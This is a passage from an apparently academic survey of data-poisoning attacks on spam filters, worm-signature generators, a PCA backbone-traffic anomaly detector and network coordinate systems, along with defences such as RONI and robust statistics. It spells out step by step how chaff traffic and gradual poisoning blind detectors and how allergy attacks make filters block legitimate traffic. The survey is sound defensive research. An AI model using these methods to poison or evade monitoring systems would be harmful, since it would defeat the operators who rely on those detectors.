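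Barreno and colleagues also found that RONI increased training time by two orders of magnitude. They calculated that each new message required retraining five small filters and testing each on 100 messages, or five million classifications for the 10,000-message inbox of the dictionary experiments. The process could be faster, since their code was unoptimized and the work can run in parallel. But SpamBayes suits RONI unusually well because it learns from a new message just by increasing some word counts, whereas a neural network has no such shortcut. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* did not run RONI on its image classifier, because that would have meant training more than 50,000 networks for each cut-off.

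Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might slow down learning. When a user correctly marks a new kind of spam, the message may look more like the ham in the small training set than like the spam, and RONI may then exclude it from training. This seems likely to happen with spam padded with stories or innocent words, and the filter might go on letting such spam through. They considered the effect hard to measure and left open whether RONI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in practice.

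### Keeping each message below the cut-off

An attacker could make the dictionary messages less extreme than those in these tests by spreading the words over more and shorter messages. Each would do less harm to a small filter and might stay below the cut-off. Nelson made this argument against limits on message size, but his tests of RONI used complete word lists. The 2008 paper does not give the lengths of the lists in its seven variants. The group's closest test of this was the focused attacks, whose messages were about as long as ordinary mail. Most of them passed, although they contained words from a single target instead of part of a dictionary.

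Like RONI, a simple limit on message length would force an attacker to split the word list across many more messages, but it would take almost no computing time. Nelson found that fewer than 0.01% of the ham messages in the TREC corpus had more than 25,000 tokens, though the corpus was missing many attachments. A rule that skipped longer messages would have excluded every message made from the full Aspell list or the long Usenet list. The Berkeley tests did not compare RONI with such a rule, so RONI's perfect score against whole dictionaries is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

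Attacks on other classifiers give stronger evidence that poison can stay below the cut-off. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* presents StingRay, an attack built from examples that each do little harm. To get a particular piece of Android malware past a detector, for instance, the attacker adds a few of the malware's features to each of several harmless apps. He uses his own copy of the classifier to estimate how much harm these apps would do, and discards the conspicuous ones. The goal is a false negative, so this is an integrity attack, but it tests RONI's assumption that a poisoned example does noticeable harm on its own.

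StingRay succeeded in half of the attempts on the malware detector, using 77 poisoned apps on average. RONI often ran out of time, and it found none of the poison in the 97 successful attacks it could process. RONI's targeted variant reversed 15% of the attacks, even though it was given the target. Few attacks succeeded on a second classifier, which predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. RONI again found none of the poison. The targeted variant reversed 40% of the attacks but also reduced the classifier's overall performance by a third.

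### Later versions

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on regression models, which predict a number instead of a label, under an attack designed to increase their error. RONI did not protect them consistently, and in one comparison the squared error was 18% higher than with no defense. Two older statistical methods were no more reliable. Only TRIM, a defense the paper introduced, worked well throughout.

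RONI can also be applied to federated learning, in which many parties, called clients, train one model together without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own examples and sends the server only its proposed change to the model. The server cannot inspect the examples, so using RONI to test the effect of each change is attractive. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes what its researchers believed to be the first attempt. They trained a model to recognize handwritten digits, using clients whose data differed greatly, and scored each change on 10,000 validation examples spread evenly over the digits. They rejected any change that scored below zero.

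Every client except one, an honest client whose data showed the digit 1, scored below zero in every round. An honest client with examples of only one digit pulls the model toward that digit and makes it worse at the other nine, so its contribution looks like an attack on evenly mixed validation data. A server that applied the rule strictly would have rejected nearly everything the honest clients sent. A more lenient cut-off would keep more of it, but the same researchers say it might also let the attack through. RONI has a similar problem when it rejects a new kind of spam, but in federated learning most clients may have unusual data.

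The 2022 work on measuring the effect of training data starts with a particular prediction rather than a message. It uses randomized experiments, in which each data source is sometimes included and sometimes left out, to find the data responsible for that prediction. Applied to mail, this could help a victim trace the messages that sent a missing bid to the spam folder, but only if the victim looks there and finds the bid.

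### Moving the thresholds

The other defense in the 2008 paper, the dynamic threshold defense, moves the filter's thresholds to account for the higher message scores an attack produces. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam. If it raised every score by the same amount, the messages would stay in the same order, and new thresholds could separate ham from spam as well as the old ones did before the attack.

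To find the thresholds, the operator splits the training mail in half, trains a filter on one half, and scores the other. For any possible threshold t, let N_S(<t) be the number of spam messages that score below t and N_H(>t) the number of ham messages that score above it. These are the messages on the wrong side of t, and the utility function g gives the share of them that are spam:

g(t) = N_S(<t) / (N_S(<t) + N_H(>t))

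As t rises, more spam falls below it and less ham remains above it, so g climbs from 0 to 1. The operator sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. For example, if 40 spam messages score below t and 760 ham messages score above it, g(t) is 40/800, or 0.05, so t becomes the boundary between ham and unsure. A version with a narrower unsure range uses 0.10 and 0.90.

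This rule does not limit how many messages fall between the two thresholds. If the scores of ham and spam overlap widely, the unsure range is also wide. A dictionary attack makes them overlap because it raises the scores of some messages much more than others. Ham with many uncommon words scores much higher after the attack. Most spam scores can hardly rise, since 80% of spam already scores above the default spam threshold of 0.9 in a clean filter of the size used for the 2010 test.

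The group tested the defense on an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The filter never labeled ham as spam, and it labeled a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But at 1% poisoning it already labeled almost all spam as unsure. Nelson and colleagues admitted that the defense had failed to separate the two kinds of mail adequately, although they counted it in their conclusion as one of two successful defenses. Nelson later gave a similar summary of a master's thesis by Udam Saini, a co-author of the 2008 paper, writing that the defense reduced false positives but increased false negatives.

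Whether such a filter is still usable depends partly on where the mail program puts unsure mail. The user in the earlier example receives 300 legitimate and 700 spam messages a week. If unsure mail stays in the inbox, nearly all 700 spam messages arrive there, and the user might as well have no filter. If it goes to a separate folder, the inbox is free of spam, but the user has to search through nearly 700 spam messages for the missing legitimate ones. That is about as much work as the undefended filter causes after an attack, but no legitimate mail sits in the spam folder, which many people never open.

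A spammer who wants the filter switched off would therefore still have a good chance of succeeding, even though no ham is labeled as spam. An attacker who wants legitimate mail in general to disappear would do worse, because users sometimes read their unsure folder. But the defense offers little against a focused attack. Such an attack raises the score of one future message and barely changes the rest, so thresholds chosen from the other messages would stay about the same.

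## Worm-signature generators taught to block legitimate traffic

In a focused attack on a spam filter, the attacker must guess the words of a private message. Web requests are easier to guess because anyone can open a page and see what request the browser sends. In 2006 two groups of researchers described ways to make automatic defenses against internet worms block legitimate requests. Both papers appeared in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection*, a conference volume edited by Zamboni and Kruegel.

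A worm is a program that spreads by exploiting a flaw in the software of other machines, then using those machines to attack more. A network can stop it at the border by discarding all traffic that contains a certain byte pattern, called a signature. Writing signatures by hand is slow, and Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) point out in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that there may be little time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. An automatic signature generator instead collects suspicious traffic, extracts byte patterns common to it, and blocks whatever matches. It is a learned filter that gets many of its training examples directly from attackers.

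### How Autograph writes a signature

*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) is an early generator of this kind that monitors traffic between a local network and the internet. Worms often look for victims by trying random addresses, so Autograph marks an outside machine as a scanner after a set number of failed connection attempts. It then copies into a pool of suspicious traffic whatever that machine sends over later successful connections to the same service, such as the web server.

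When the pool is large enough, Autograph cuts each transmission into blocks and picks the block that occurs in the most transmissions. It keeps adding blocks until a preset share of the transmissions contain at least one of them. Each chosen block becomes a signature.

The content determines where one block ends and the next begins. Autograph computes a number r from every two adjacent bytes and ends a block wherever r = B (mod a), where B is fixed and a controls the average block length. If one copy of a worm contains a few extra bytes, only the boundaries near them change, and the other blocks still match. A minimum block length m keeps signatures from being too general.

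Autograph also has two safeguards against blocking normal traffic. It ignores content blocks that come from too few machines, since a single misconfigured computer can look like a scanner. During a trial period, the operator checks the signatures by hand and exempts those that match legitimate traffic. Autograph never uses an exempt pattern, or any part of one, as a signature.

### The allergy attack

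Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, introduced the term "allergy attack" for any attack that makes a generator produce signatures matching normal traffic. In the Berkeley group's terms, this is a causative availability attack, and an attacker can target a single web page with it.

To attack Autograph, the attacker first gets his machines marked as scanners, which takes only some failed connections. The machines then connect to the web server normally and repeatedly request the page he wants blocked. Autograph puts these harmless requests in its suspicious pool because they come from marked machines. Since the requests are nearly identical, it turns their common bytes into a signature and blocks the page for other visitors.

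The attack still works if the operator has exempted every block of the request. Suppose Autograph normally cuts a request for "/users/mok/index.html" after "/users/", and both parts are exempt. The attacker sends only the fragment "s/mok/index.html". Cutting at the usual place would leave a two-byte block, which is below the minimum length, so Autograph extends the block past that point. The new block contains bytes from both exempt blocks and is not part of either, so Autograph can use it as a signature. The attacker does not know where the cuts fall, but can try many random fragments.

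Chung and Mok tested this harder version on three pages of their university's website, after exempting every block found in requests for those pages and five related ones. Two attacking machines each sent the same 30 random fragments 50 times, or 3,000 connections per round. The fragments were 40 to 160 bytes long, and they varied Autograph's average and minimum block lengths. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as the minimum block, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced one or more signatures. One signature is enough to block requests for a page, because a pattern taken from a request also matches the whole request.

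Many of the signatures were much broader than the attacker needed and matched every web request from Internet Explorer, the browser used in the test. This was presumably because the fragments included text that the browser adds to each request. Visitors with other browsers would mostly have been unaffected, unless the attacker repeated the procedure for those browsers.

Chung and Mok ran the actual Autograph software but gave it only recordings of the attacking machines' traffic. On a live network, other scanners would also have contributed to the pool, so the attacker's fragments would have been a smaller share of it. They argued that 20 machines sending each fragment 200 times would easily overcome this, which is plausible but untested.

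They also examined the published designs of eight other systems without running them. One of these, FLIPS, writes a signature only after a highly reliable detector has caught a real attack in progress. It then searches its store of odd-looking web requests for the one most similar to the captured attack code. It measures similarity as

2C / (S₁ + S₂)

where C is the length of the longest stretch of bytes that the two have in common, and S₁ and S₂ are their total lengths. According to Chung and Mok, an attacker could take a legitimate request of 475 bytes, add 100 bytes of gibberish, and send it together with a real attack that carries a copy of the padded request in place of its code. The detector correctly stops the attack, but FLIPS picks the padded request as the closest match and makes it the signature. The similarity between the ordinary request and this signature is 2 · 475 / (475 +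 575), or 0.90, which is well above the level at which FLIPS blocks. Reliable detection makes the attack riskier and more complicated, since the attacker needs a working exploit, but does not prevent it.

### Checking signatures against normal traffic

An obvious remedy is to compare each new signature with a corpus of normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much. EarlyBird's designers had suggested this, and Polygraph, a later generator, checks its signatures in a similar way. Chung and Mok objected to the time this takes. Polygraph's designers had reported that generating signatures from a fairly small pool of suspicious traffic took "under ten minutes" with a corpus of five days of web traffic, which is slow against a fast worm.

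Other checks also have problems. Kim and Karp proposed having many sites vet each other's signatures, but an attacker can target all the sites at once. A person could approve every signature, but automation was meant to avoid that delay. Chung and Mok added that, in practice, administrators turn off a generator that asks for a manual check each time.

A more basic weakness is that a corpus contains only past traffic. Chung and Mok's "type II allergy attack" exploits this by targeting requests that nobody has sent yet. News sites often put the date in their page addresses, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence, so an attacker could train the generator on requests for next week's news or the next bulletin. The resulting signature matches nothing in the corpus, so it passes the check and starts blocking visitors when the page appears. It also leaves most other traffic unaffected,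 which makes it harder to notice.

Chung and Mok only outlined this attack in 2006. Their follow-up, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), presented two attacks that a corpus check cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They tested Polygraph and Hamsa, a similar generator, and estimated the damage with a measure based on PageRank, which rates web pages by the links between them. They concluded that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com.

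An operator could keep checking signatures against current traffic after installing them. That would reveal the bad signature once people started requesting the new page. However, a worm outbreak would also cause a sudden burst of matching traffic, so the operator would still have to work out which was happening.

### The correlated outlier attack

The other group attacked its own system. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) introduced a signature generator for polymorphic worms, which change most of their bytes with every infection. Some bytes must stay the same for the exploit to work, so Polygraph looks for several short patterns, or tokens, instead of one long one. A year later, *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) described ways to mislead it.

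One of Polygraph's learners works much like a Bayesian spam filter. It keeps only tokens that are more common in the suspicious pool than in a pool of innocuous traffic. If P(t|+) is the share of suspicious samples that contain token t, and P(t|−) the share of innocuous samples that do, a transmission with tokens t₁, t₂, … gets the score

P(t₁|+)/P(t₁|−) · P(t₂|+)/P(t₂|−) · …

Polygraph blocks the transmission if the score exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that it would block at most a chosen percentage F of the innocuous pool.

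In the correlated outlier attack, the worm's author finds a kind of legitimate request that makes up a small share of traffic and contains several tokens rarely found elsewhere. He puts a random selection of these tokens into each copy of the worm. Suppose there are ten such tokens, they all occur together in 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm contains three of them. Suppose also that the bytes the worm needs in order to work occur in one legitimate request in 10,000. Each added token then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of innocuous ones, which multiplies a score by 6:

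| Transmission | Score |
|---|---|
| Legitimate request with none of the tokens | 1 |
| Worm without added tokens | 10,000 |
| Worm with three of the ten tokens | 6³ · 10,000, or about 2.2 million |
| Legitimate request with all ten tokens | 6¹⁰, or about 60 million |

The legitimate request now scores higher than the worm, so no threshold can block the worm and let that request through. This is why the worm's author includes only some of the ten tokens in each copy. If every copy contained all ten, the worm would always outscore the legitimate requests, and a threshold between the two would still work.

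In general, let the worm's author choose α tokens and put a fraction β of them in each copy. If each token occurs in a share p of innocuous traffic, and the worm's necessary bytes in a share w, the attack works when p < β and

(β/p)^(α(1−β)) ≥ 1/w

The attacker can't see the defender's pool, so he has to estimate p. With β at 30% and w at one in 10,000, the formula allows each token to occur in up to 2.2% of innocuous traffic if he uses five tokens, 8% if he uses ten, and 26% if he uses a hundred. Newsome and colleagues concluded that he has plenty of room for error in his estimate.

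The operator's setting for F determines whether the attack lets the worm through or blocks legitimate requests. If F is 1% and the imitated requests make up 5% of traffic, Polygraph raises its threshold above their score and misses every copy of the worm. If they make up 0.5%, Polygraph blocks the worm and all of those requests too, which could include every request to log in or place an order. Collecting more worm samples does not help, because they all have the same misleading pattern.

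The attack depends heavily on the "naive" assumption that tokens occur independently. The learner multiplies the ten ratios as if they were separate pieces of evidence, although no worm sample in the example contains all ten tokens. A learner that modeled combinations of tokens could detect this. Newsome and colleagues thought the attack might still work on some of these learners, depending on their design, and noted that such learners need much more training data.

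An attacker who starts early can also plant tokens in the innocuous pool. Polygraph builds this pool from old traffic so that an attacker who has just discovered a flaw cannot fill it with samples of the new worm. But he can invent tokens before he knows of any flaw, send them in harmless requests, and add them to a worm later, knowing roughly how common they are in the defender's pool.

Nelson and others objected that nobody had evaluated the correlated outlier attack against a real system. Newsome and colleagues had run Polygraph on worm samples based on a real exploit, but they were testing a different attack, in which useless tokens make signatures so specific that they miss later copies of the worm. For the correlated outlier attack, they derived the condition under which it works and plotted the values that satisfy it. The derivation is sound for the scoring rule, so the objection is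 mainly about whether an attacker could find enough suitable tokens in real traffic.

### How this compares with spam

Two years before the Berkeley group tested its dictionary attack, Newsome and colleagues noted that the same attack should work on Bayesian spam filters. They suggested filling spam with phrases from job offers. A filter trained on this spam might hide a real offer, and a cautious user might hesitate to mark such a message as spam. They doubted that tailoring the words to one person would be worthwhile for a spammer, although a rival bidder would have a different motive.

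In a correlated outlier attack, as in the dictionary attack, the defender labels the worm samples correctly, and the harm comes from the innocent features they carry. But in the allergy attack on Autograph, the requests in the suspicious pool are harmless and only their senders are hostile. A detector that checked whether each request exploited the server would keep these requests out of the pool, but it would still let in the genuine worms used in a correlated outlier attack.

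A spammer who sends a dictionary can include every word because he does not care if the filter blocks those messages, but the worm's author has to limit how many tokens he uses so that his copies score lower than legitimate traffic.

Worm defenders have an advantage over spam filters because a worm must contain the bytes that trigger the flaw it exploits. Vigilante, one of the systems Chung and Mok examined, replays an attack on an isolated copy of the vulnerable program and identifies the properties of the input that led to the takeover. Its signatures describe only those properties and leave out any innocent text around them, and Chung and Mok found no way to mount an allergy attack on it. Newsome and colleagues also recommended this approach, though it is harder to deploy because the defender has to run the vulnerable software under close monitoring. Generators that only compare byte patterns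 have a more lasting problem. Venkataraman and colleagues derived limits on how quickly any such generator can find the right signature while an adversary interferes. Spam filters can't use a similar replay, because a spam message has no part that must be present for it to work.

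## How extra traffic blinds an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, unlike spam filters and worm-signature generators, which learn from examples of harmful items. An attacker can therefore weaken the detector by changing what passes for normal. The Berkeley group demonstrated this on a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) had designed it to spot sudden surges, in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. Rubinstein and colleagues outlined the attack in a two-page abstract in 2008. The full study, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), compared three ways of poisoning the detector and proposed a more robust detector. Nelson's dissertation describes the same work in detail.

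### From link measurements to an alarm

A backbone network joins sites, roughly one per city, where customers' traffic enters and leaves. All the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another makes up a flow. The operator wants to detect a surge in any flow, because it may be a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a victim so much traffic that it can't serve anyone else. But the operator can readily measure only the total traffic on each link, and a surge in one flow is hard to see in a total that includes many others.

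The experiments used traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites and 15 connections between them. Each connection counts as two links, one per direction, and each site adds one link in and one link out, for a total of 54. The links carry 144 flows, one for every combination of entry and exit site, and a flow crosses 4.5 links on average.

Let x be the 54 link measurements for one five-minute interval. Let R_q be a list of 54 ones and zeros that marks which links flow q crosses. If flow q carries an extra δ units of traffic, x becomes x + δR_q.

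A few large flows account for most of the traffic, so the links that share them rise and fall together. Lakhina and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. A direction here is a fixed pattern across the links, such as "these five rise together while the others stay the same". The detector learns its model of normal traffic from one week of measurements:

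1. Subtract each link's average for the week, c, so that only the deviations remain.
2. Find the direction in which the deviations have the largest variance, that is, the largest average square.
3. Among the directions at right angles to those already found, find the one with the largest variance, and repeat until there are K directions.

On Abilene, four directions capture most of the variance in all 54 links. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, the residual is the part of a new measurement that they do not account for:

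r = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c)

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold Q. A standard formula, the Q-statistic, sets Q so that only a chosen small share of normal intervals should trigger an alarm, assuming the residuals follow a bell curve.

A flood of size δ on flow q changes the residual by δ(I − VVᵀ)R_q. Nelson calls the length of (I − VVᵀ)R_q the flow's residual rate, the change in the residual per unit of extra traffic. A flow with a rate near zero lies almost entirely within the directions that the detector accepts as normal, so even a large flood on it is unlikely to trigger an alarm. With clean training data, 99% of the Abilene flows had a median rate above 1. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which an attacker could have flooded undetected without preparation. To do the same on any other flow, the attacker would first have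 to lower its rate.

### How higher variance hides a flood

For example, suppose a network has two links and the detector retains one direction. Deviations on link 1 have a variance of 100, those on link 2 have a variance of 25, and their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is 20. The direction of largest variance is then (0.97, 0.24), so the detector treats variation mostly on link 1 as normal.

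Now a flood adds 40 units to link 2 on top of average traffic. The retained direction accounts for 40 × 0.24, or about 9.7 units, and 9.7 squared is 94. The squared residual is therefore 1,600 − 94, or about 1,506.

If the attacker makes link 2 vary more during the training week, the retained direction turns toward link 2 and accounts for more of the same flood. The table also gives the threshold that one normal interval in a thousand would exceed, assuming that deviations follow a bell curve:

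| Link 2's deviations in training | Covariance matrix | Retained direction | Squared residual of the flood | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | [[100, 20], [20, 25]] | (0.97, 0.24) | 1,506 | 217 |
| Doubled | [[100, 40], [40, 100]] | (0.71, 0.71) | 800 | 650 |
| Tripled | [[100, 60], [60, 225]] | (0.37, 0.93) | 223 | 821 |

The flood only just sets off an alarm when the deviations are twice as large, and passes easily when they are three times as large. In the second case, the residual has shrunk to about a seventh of its original size, and the threshold has nearly quadrupled because the single retained direction now explains less of the ordinary variation on link 1.

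The example simplifies the real attack. A real attacker can only add traffic, which raises the peaks on a link and the average but cannot deepen the dips. His traffic also crosses every link on the route, and the real detector keeps four directions out of 54. In both cases, PCA picks the directions with the most variance, whether customers or an attacker caused it.

### Choosing when to send the chaff

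The attacker in these experiments wants to send a flood from one site to another without the network operator noticing. He controls customers' machines or a router at the entry site. During the week before the flood, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. He does not delay or remove other people's traffic. He does not falsify the link counts, because false counts from one site would disagree with those of its neighbors.

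The detector subtracts the average, so chaff has an effect only if the attacker sends it unevenly, and the effect grows with the unevenness. Suppose he can send an average of 10 units per interval. Sending 10 units every time adds no variance, sending 20 units half the time adds 100, and sending 100 units in one interval out of ten adds 900.

The study compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An uninformed attacker, who knows nothing about the traffic, decides at random in each interval whether to send a fixed amount θ or nothing.

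A locally informed attacker can see how much traffic is entering at his own site. He might intercept the monitoring reports that many networks send out, or read the figures from a router he has taken over. He uses a scheme called Add-More-If-Bigger, which sends the following amount in interval t:

a(t) = (max{0, x_s(t) − α})^θ

Here x_s(t) is the current traffic on the entry link and α is usually its average. If θ is 2, for example, the attacker adds 9 units when traffic is 3 units above average, 100 units when it is 10 above, and nothing when it is below average. This concentrates the chaff in a few intervals. It also puts the chaff on top of existing peaks, which increases the variance further because the chaff and the existing traffic rise together.

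A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere in the network. Nobody could do this in practice. The group included him to find out how much damage any attack of this kind could do. Ideally he would choose the chaff that lets the largest possible flood through, but that problem is too hard to solve exactly. He instead solves an easier one:

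maximize ‖(X + A)R_q‖, with every entry of A at least 0 and the total chaff within a fixed limit

X is the table of the week's link deviations, and A is the table of chaff. The simplification assumes, among other things, that normal traffic varies equally in all K retained directions and not at all in the others. Nelson acknowledged that the variation in the retained directions is not equal in practice, so this attacker's results are not a strict upper limit.

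In this solution, the attacker puts all his chaff on the route he plans to flood. Chaff might be expected to work better on a very large flow that shares a few links with the target, because large flows largely determine the retained directions, but the solution doesn't use such flows. A locally informed attacker therefore loses nothing by being unable to reach other routes. His only disadvantage is that he knows less about when to send the chaff.

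### What one week of chaff achieved

For the main experiment, the group trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They chose these two of 24 weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods in them. They poisoned each of the 144 flows in separate trials and then simulated a flood in every five-minute interval of the test week.

Without chaff the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. The effect of chaff depended on the attacker's knowledge and on how much he raised the average traffic on the links along his route:

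| Attacker | Average increase in link traffic | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% |
| Locally informed | 10% | 28% |
| Locally informed | about 18% | 50% |
| Globally informed | 10% | 38% |
| Globally informed | 30% | about 90% |

The uninformed attacker was the least successful. The 2008 abstract reported a 24% miss rate for the locally informed attacker at the same 10% traffic increase, up from a baseline of about 4%. It also reported that 4% extra traffic doubled the miss rate. The later figure of 28% appears in both Nelson's dissertation and the 2011 overview by Huang and colleagues, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

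A 10% increase on a link is large compared with a single flow, because each link carries many flows. If 144 flows cross 4.5 links each, the average link carries 12 of them, so adding 10% to every link on a route takes about 1.2 times the traffic of an average flow. The attacker roughly doubles the traffic between the two sites, or multiplies it many times over if the flow is normally small. An operator who could measure flows directly would see this at once, but the detector was designed for operators who see only link totals, and the attack works against them. Nelson considered the 30% increase too risky for an attacker, because the chaff would probably attract attention.

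Retaining more directions does not help, as Rubinstein and colleagues confirmed in 2008. Each additional direction leaves less in the residual, so it cannot make a given flood stand out more.

The group created artificial floods by replacing a flow's traffic in one interval with a large fixed volume, the same for every flow, as Lakhina and colleagues had done. That volume is an enormous surge on a small flow but may stand out much less on the largest. Nelson accepted this drawback because a fixed volume made detectors easier to compare and matched earlier work.

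The experiment also counted each five-minute interval as a separate attack. A flood that lasts an hour gives the detector twelve chances to raise the one alarm the operator needs. A detector that missed 28% of intervals would miss two in a row only 8% of the time if the misses were independent. They are probably not independent, because some routes are easier to hide in than others, so an attacker's success could be well above or below the average depending on the route.

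Measuring false alarms was harder because nobody knew which parts of the real traffic were normal. The group compared each flow with a smoothed version of itself and counted a measurement as normal unless it was among the 1% that differed most. This leaves out the harmless but irregular traffic that is most likely to cause false alarms, so the reported rates may be too low.

### Raising the chaff slowly

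A sudden increase in traffic may alert the operator, and the detector may flag the chaff. In the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more every week. The operator discards flagged intervals before retraining the detector each week. But the current detector was trained on last week's traffic, which included only slightly less chaff of the same kind, so this week's chaff looks almost normal. Each retrained detector then accepts a little more chaff than the last.

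Nelson reports the following results for the locally informed attacker. Weekly growth is the increase in average traffic on the attacked links from one week to the next:

| Weekly growth | Floods missed | Chaff discarded before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 50% after ten weeks | about 5% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | about 5% |
| 15% | over 70% after three weeks | more at first, about 5% after a month |

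So even at 15% growth, the filtering step keeps out a substantial share of the chaff only for the first month, and by the end of that month the detector already misses most floods.

The slow attack ends up needing about as much extra traffic as the fast one. At 5% growth per week, the attacked links carry about 16% more traffic after three weeks than before the attack, compared with the 18% increase that gave an even chance of escaping detection in a single week. At 2% growth, they carry about 22% more after ten weeks. The slow attack helps the attacker because traffic changes little from one week to the next. It also requires planning ahead, which is possible when the target is a known date, such as an election or a major sports event.

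These results come from simulated traffic. The group fitted a mixture of daily, weekly and shorter cycles to each Abilene flow, then added random noise and occasional bursts, so the simulated weeks differ only in this random variation and in the chaff. Nelson argued that such steady traffic is ideal for the detector, so an attack that works there should also work in conditions less favorable to the detector. That seems likely for the miss rate, but real traffic could make the attack less predictable, since changes in other flows would also move the retained directions.

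Nelson used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without an attack. He was unsure whether this was peculiar to the data set. He also cites 2007 work by Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, who found that the method is sensitive to the number of directions retained and that ordinary routing failures can distort its model. Operators would therefore face some of the weakness that the chaff exploits even if nobody attacked the detector.

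### Is this an availability attack?

The Berkeley group classed the chaff attack as an integrity attack, but its most severe results look more like a loss of the whole detector. Nelson tested whether a different threshold would help by measuring the share of floods caught and the share of normal traffic flagged across the threshold's full range. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the average results were close to those of a detector that raises alarms at random. To catch 90% of the floods, the operator would have to accept alarms in about 90% of normal intervals, or about 1,800 alarms a week.

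However, the operator receives those alarms only if he lowers the threshold. With the usual threshold, the detection and false-alarm rates both fall as the chaff increases. In the two-link example, too, the threshold rises from 217 to 821. The poisoned detector raises fewer alarms than the clean one, so an operator who judged it by its false alarms would think it had improved. He would have no reason to switch it off, which is what the attacker wants. The near-random results are also for floods on the poisoned route, and they do not show that the detector fails equally on other routes. The group's attack is better called an integrity attack, although it could lead to more false alarms if the operator discovered the missed floods and lowered the threshold to catch them.

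Rubinstein and colleagues left the reverse attack, which would raise the false-alarm rate directly, for future work, and nobody seems to have tested it since. Nelson's dissertation reports only evasion, and the open questions at the end of its chapter on the detector do not mention false alarms. In 2011 Huang and colleagues wrote that the attacker's broad control over unlabeled traffic made both integrity and availability attacks "potentially feasible", but their account of the detector covers only missed floods.

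In the two-link example, such an attack might work by making the training week unusually calm. The attacker could add traffic when link 2 is quiet. If in each interval he adds half the difference between the current traffic and the usual peak, he halves all the deviations on the link, and the detector sets its threshold at about 56 instead of 217. Tilting the retained direction is not enough, because the threshold rises with it. After training on the tripled deviations in the last row of the table, the detector would raise no more alarms on ordinary traffic without chaff than it did before.

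Once the chaff stops, the link's ordinary variation returns, and about 11% of normal intervals exceed the new threshold. That causes more than 200 false alarms a week instead of two, and the drop in average traffic would add more. On a real backbone, the attacker would have to smooth links that carry many flows he doesn't control, which might take far more traffic than the evasion attack. A careful operator might also notice that the alarms began just after the link's average traffic fell.

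### Frog-boiling a network's coordinates

A similar gradual attack on another kind of system did disrupt service, and it also made a filter reject honest data. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) studies network coordinate systems, which give every machine a position on a virtual map so that the distance between two machines predicts a message's round-trip time between them. File-sharing programs can use the map to find nearby machines without timing every possible connection, and one popular program, Azureus, already did.

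In Vivaldi, a widely used system of this kind, each machine regularly requests positions from some of the others and times the replies. It then moves its own position a little closer to theirs if the replies arrive faster than the map predicts, or farther away if they arrive more slowly. A machine that reports a false position can therefore push others to the wrong place. To prevent this, Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed in 2007 that each machine compare incoming reports with recent ones and ignore those that fall too far outside the usual range.

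The frog-boiling attacker stays inside that range by first reporting a position slightly off from the victim's, then moving each later report a little further toward some distant point. The victim moves a little each time it accepts a report, and it adds the accepted report to the history it uses to judge the next one.

Chan-Tin and colleagues tested this on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research machines, of which they estimated about 400 were available. They let the map settle for two hours before the attackers joined. Without an attack, the median relative error of the predicted travel times was about 0.1. With only 5% of the machines malicious, it was above 0.5 after 1,000 minutes, so a typical prediction was wrong by more than half the true time. For comparison, they ran a cruder attack on a system with no filter. In that test, 11% of the machines reported random positions and the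 error stayed between 0.20 and 0.23, less than half of what the patient attack eventually caused on the filtered system.

The attack was also fairly quick. The error began to rise about four hours after the attackers joined when they used steps of 1 or 2 milliseconds, and after about two hours with steps of 5 or 10. In another test, attackers who made up 6% of the network pushed 37% of the machines one way and 57% the other, splitting the map into two groups that kept drifting apart. In a third, attackers tried to appear as close as possible to their victims, and an attacker was a victim's nearest neighbor 41% of the time. In a file-sharing network, the victim might then turn to the attacker first for every file.

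Here the map is the service, and it stops being useful as the attack proceeds, whereas a poisoned traffic detector leaves the network working normally until the flood arrives. The filter also adds to the damage. Once an attacker has pushed some machines far enough away on the map, the rest of the network rejects their reports as outliers, even though the reports are honest. The victims still accept reports from the rest of the network, which pull them partway back, so the attack works only if the attacker pushes harder. The rejected honest reports are false positives, so the attack meets even the narrower definition of an availability attack.

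Chan-Tin and colleagues concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such a system, and that machines need some way to verify what others report. They tested one filter at one setting, and expected a second published filter to fail in the same way but did not test it. A stricter setting would force the attacker to take smaller steps, but it would also make each machine ignore more honest reports and so estimate its own position less accurately, even when nobody is attacking.

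## Robust statistics as a defense for anomaly detectors

Chaff works because PCA measures spread by variance, which squares every deviation, so a few very large values can outweigh all the others. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few extreme values cannot ruin. Rubinstein and colleagues used such estimates to build ANTIDOTE, a replacement for the PCA detector, and published it together with their attack on that detector.

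### Why variance is easy to poison

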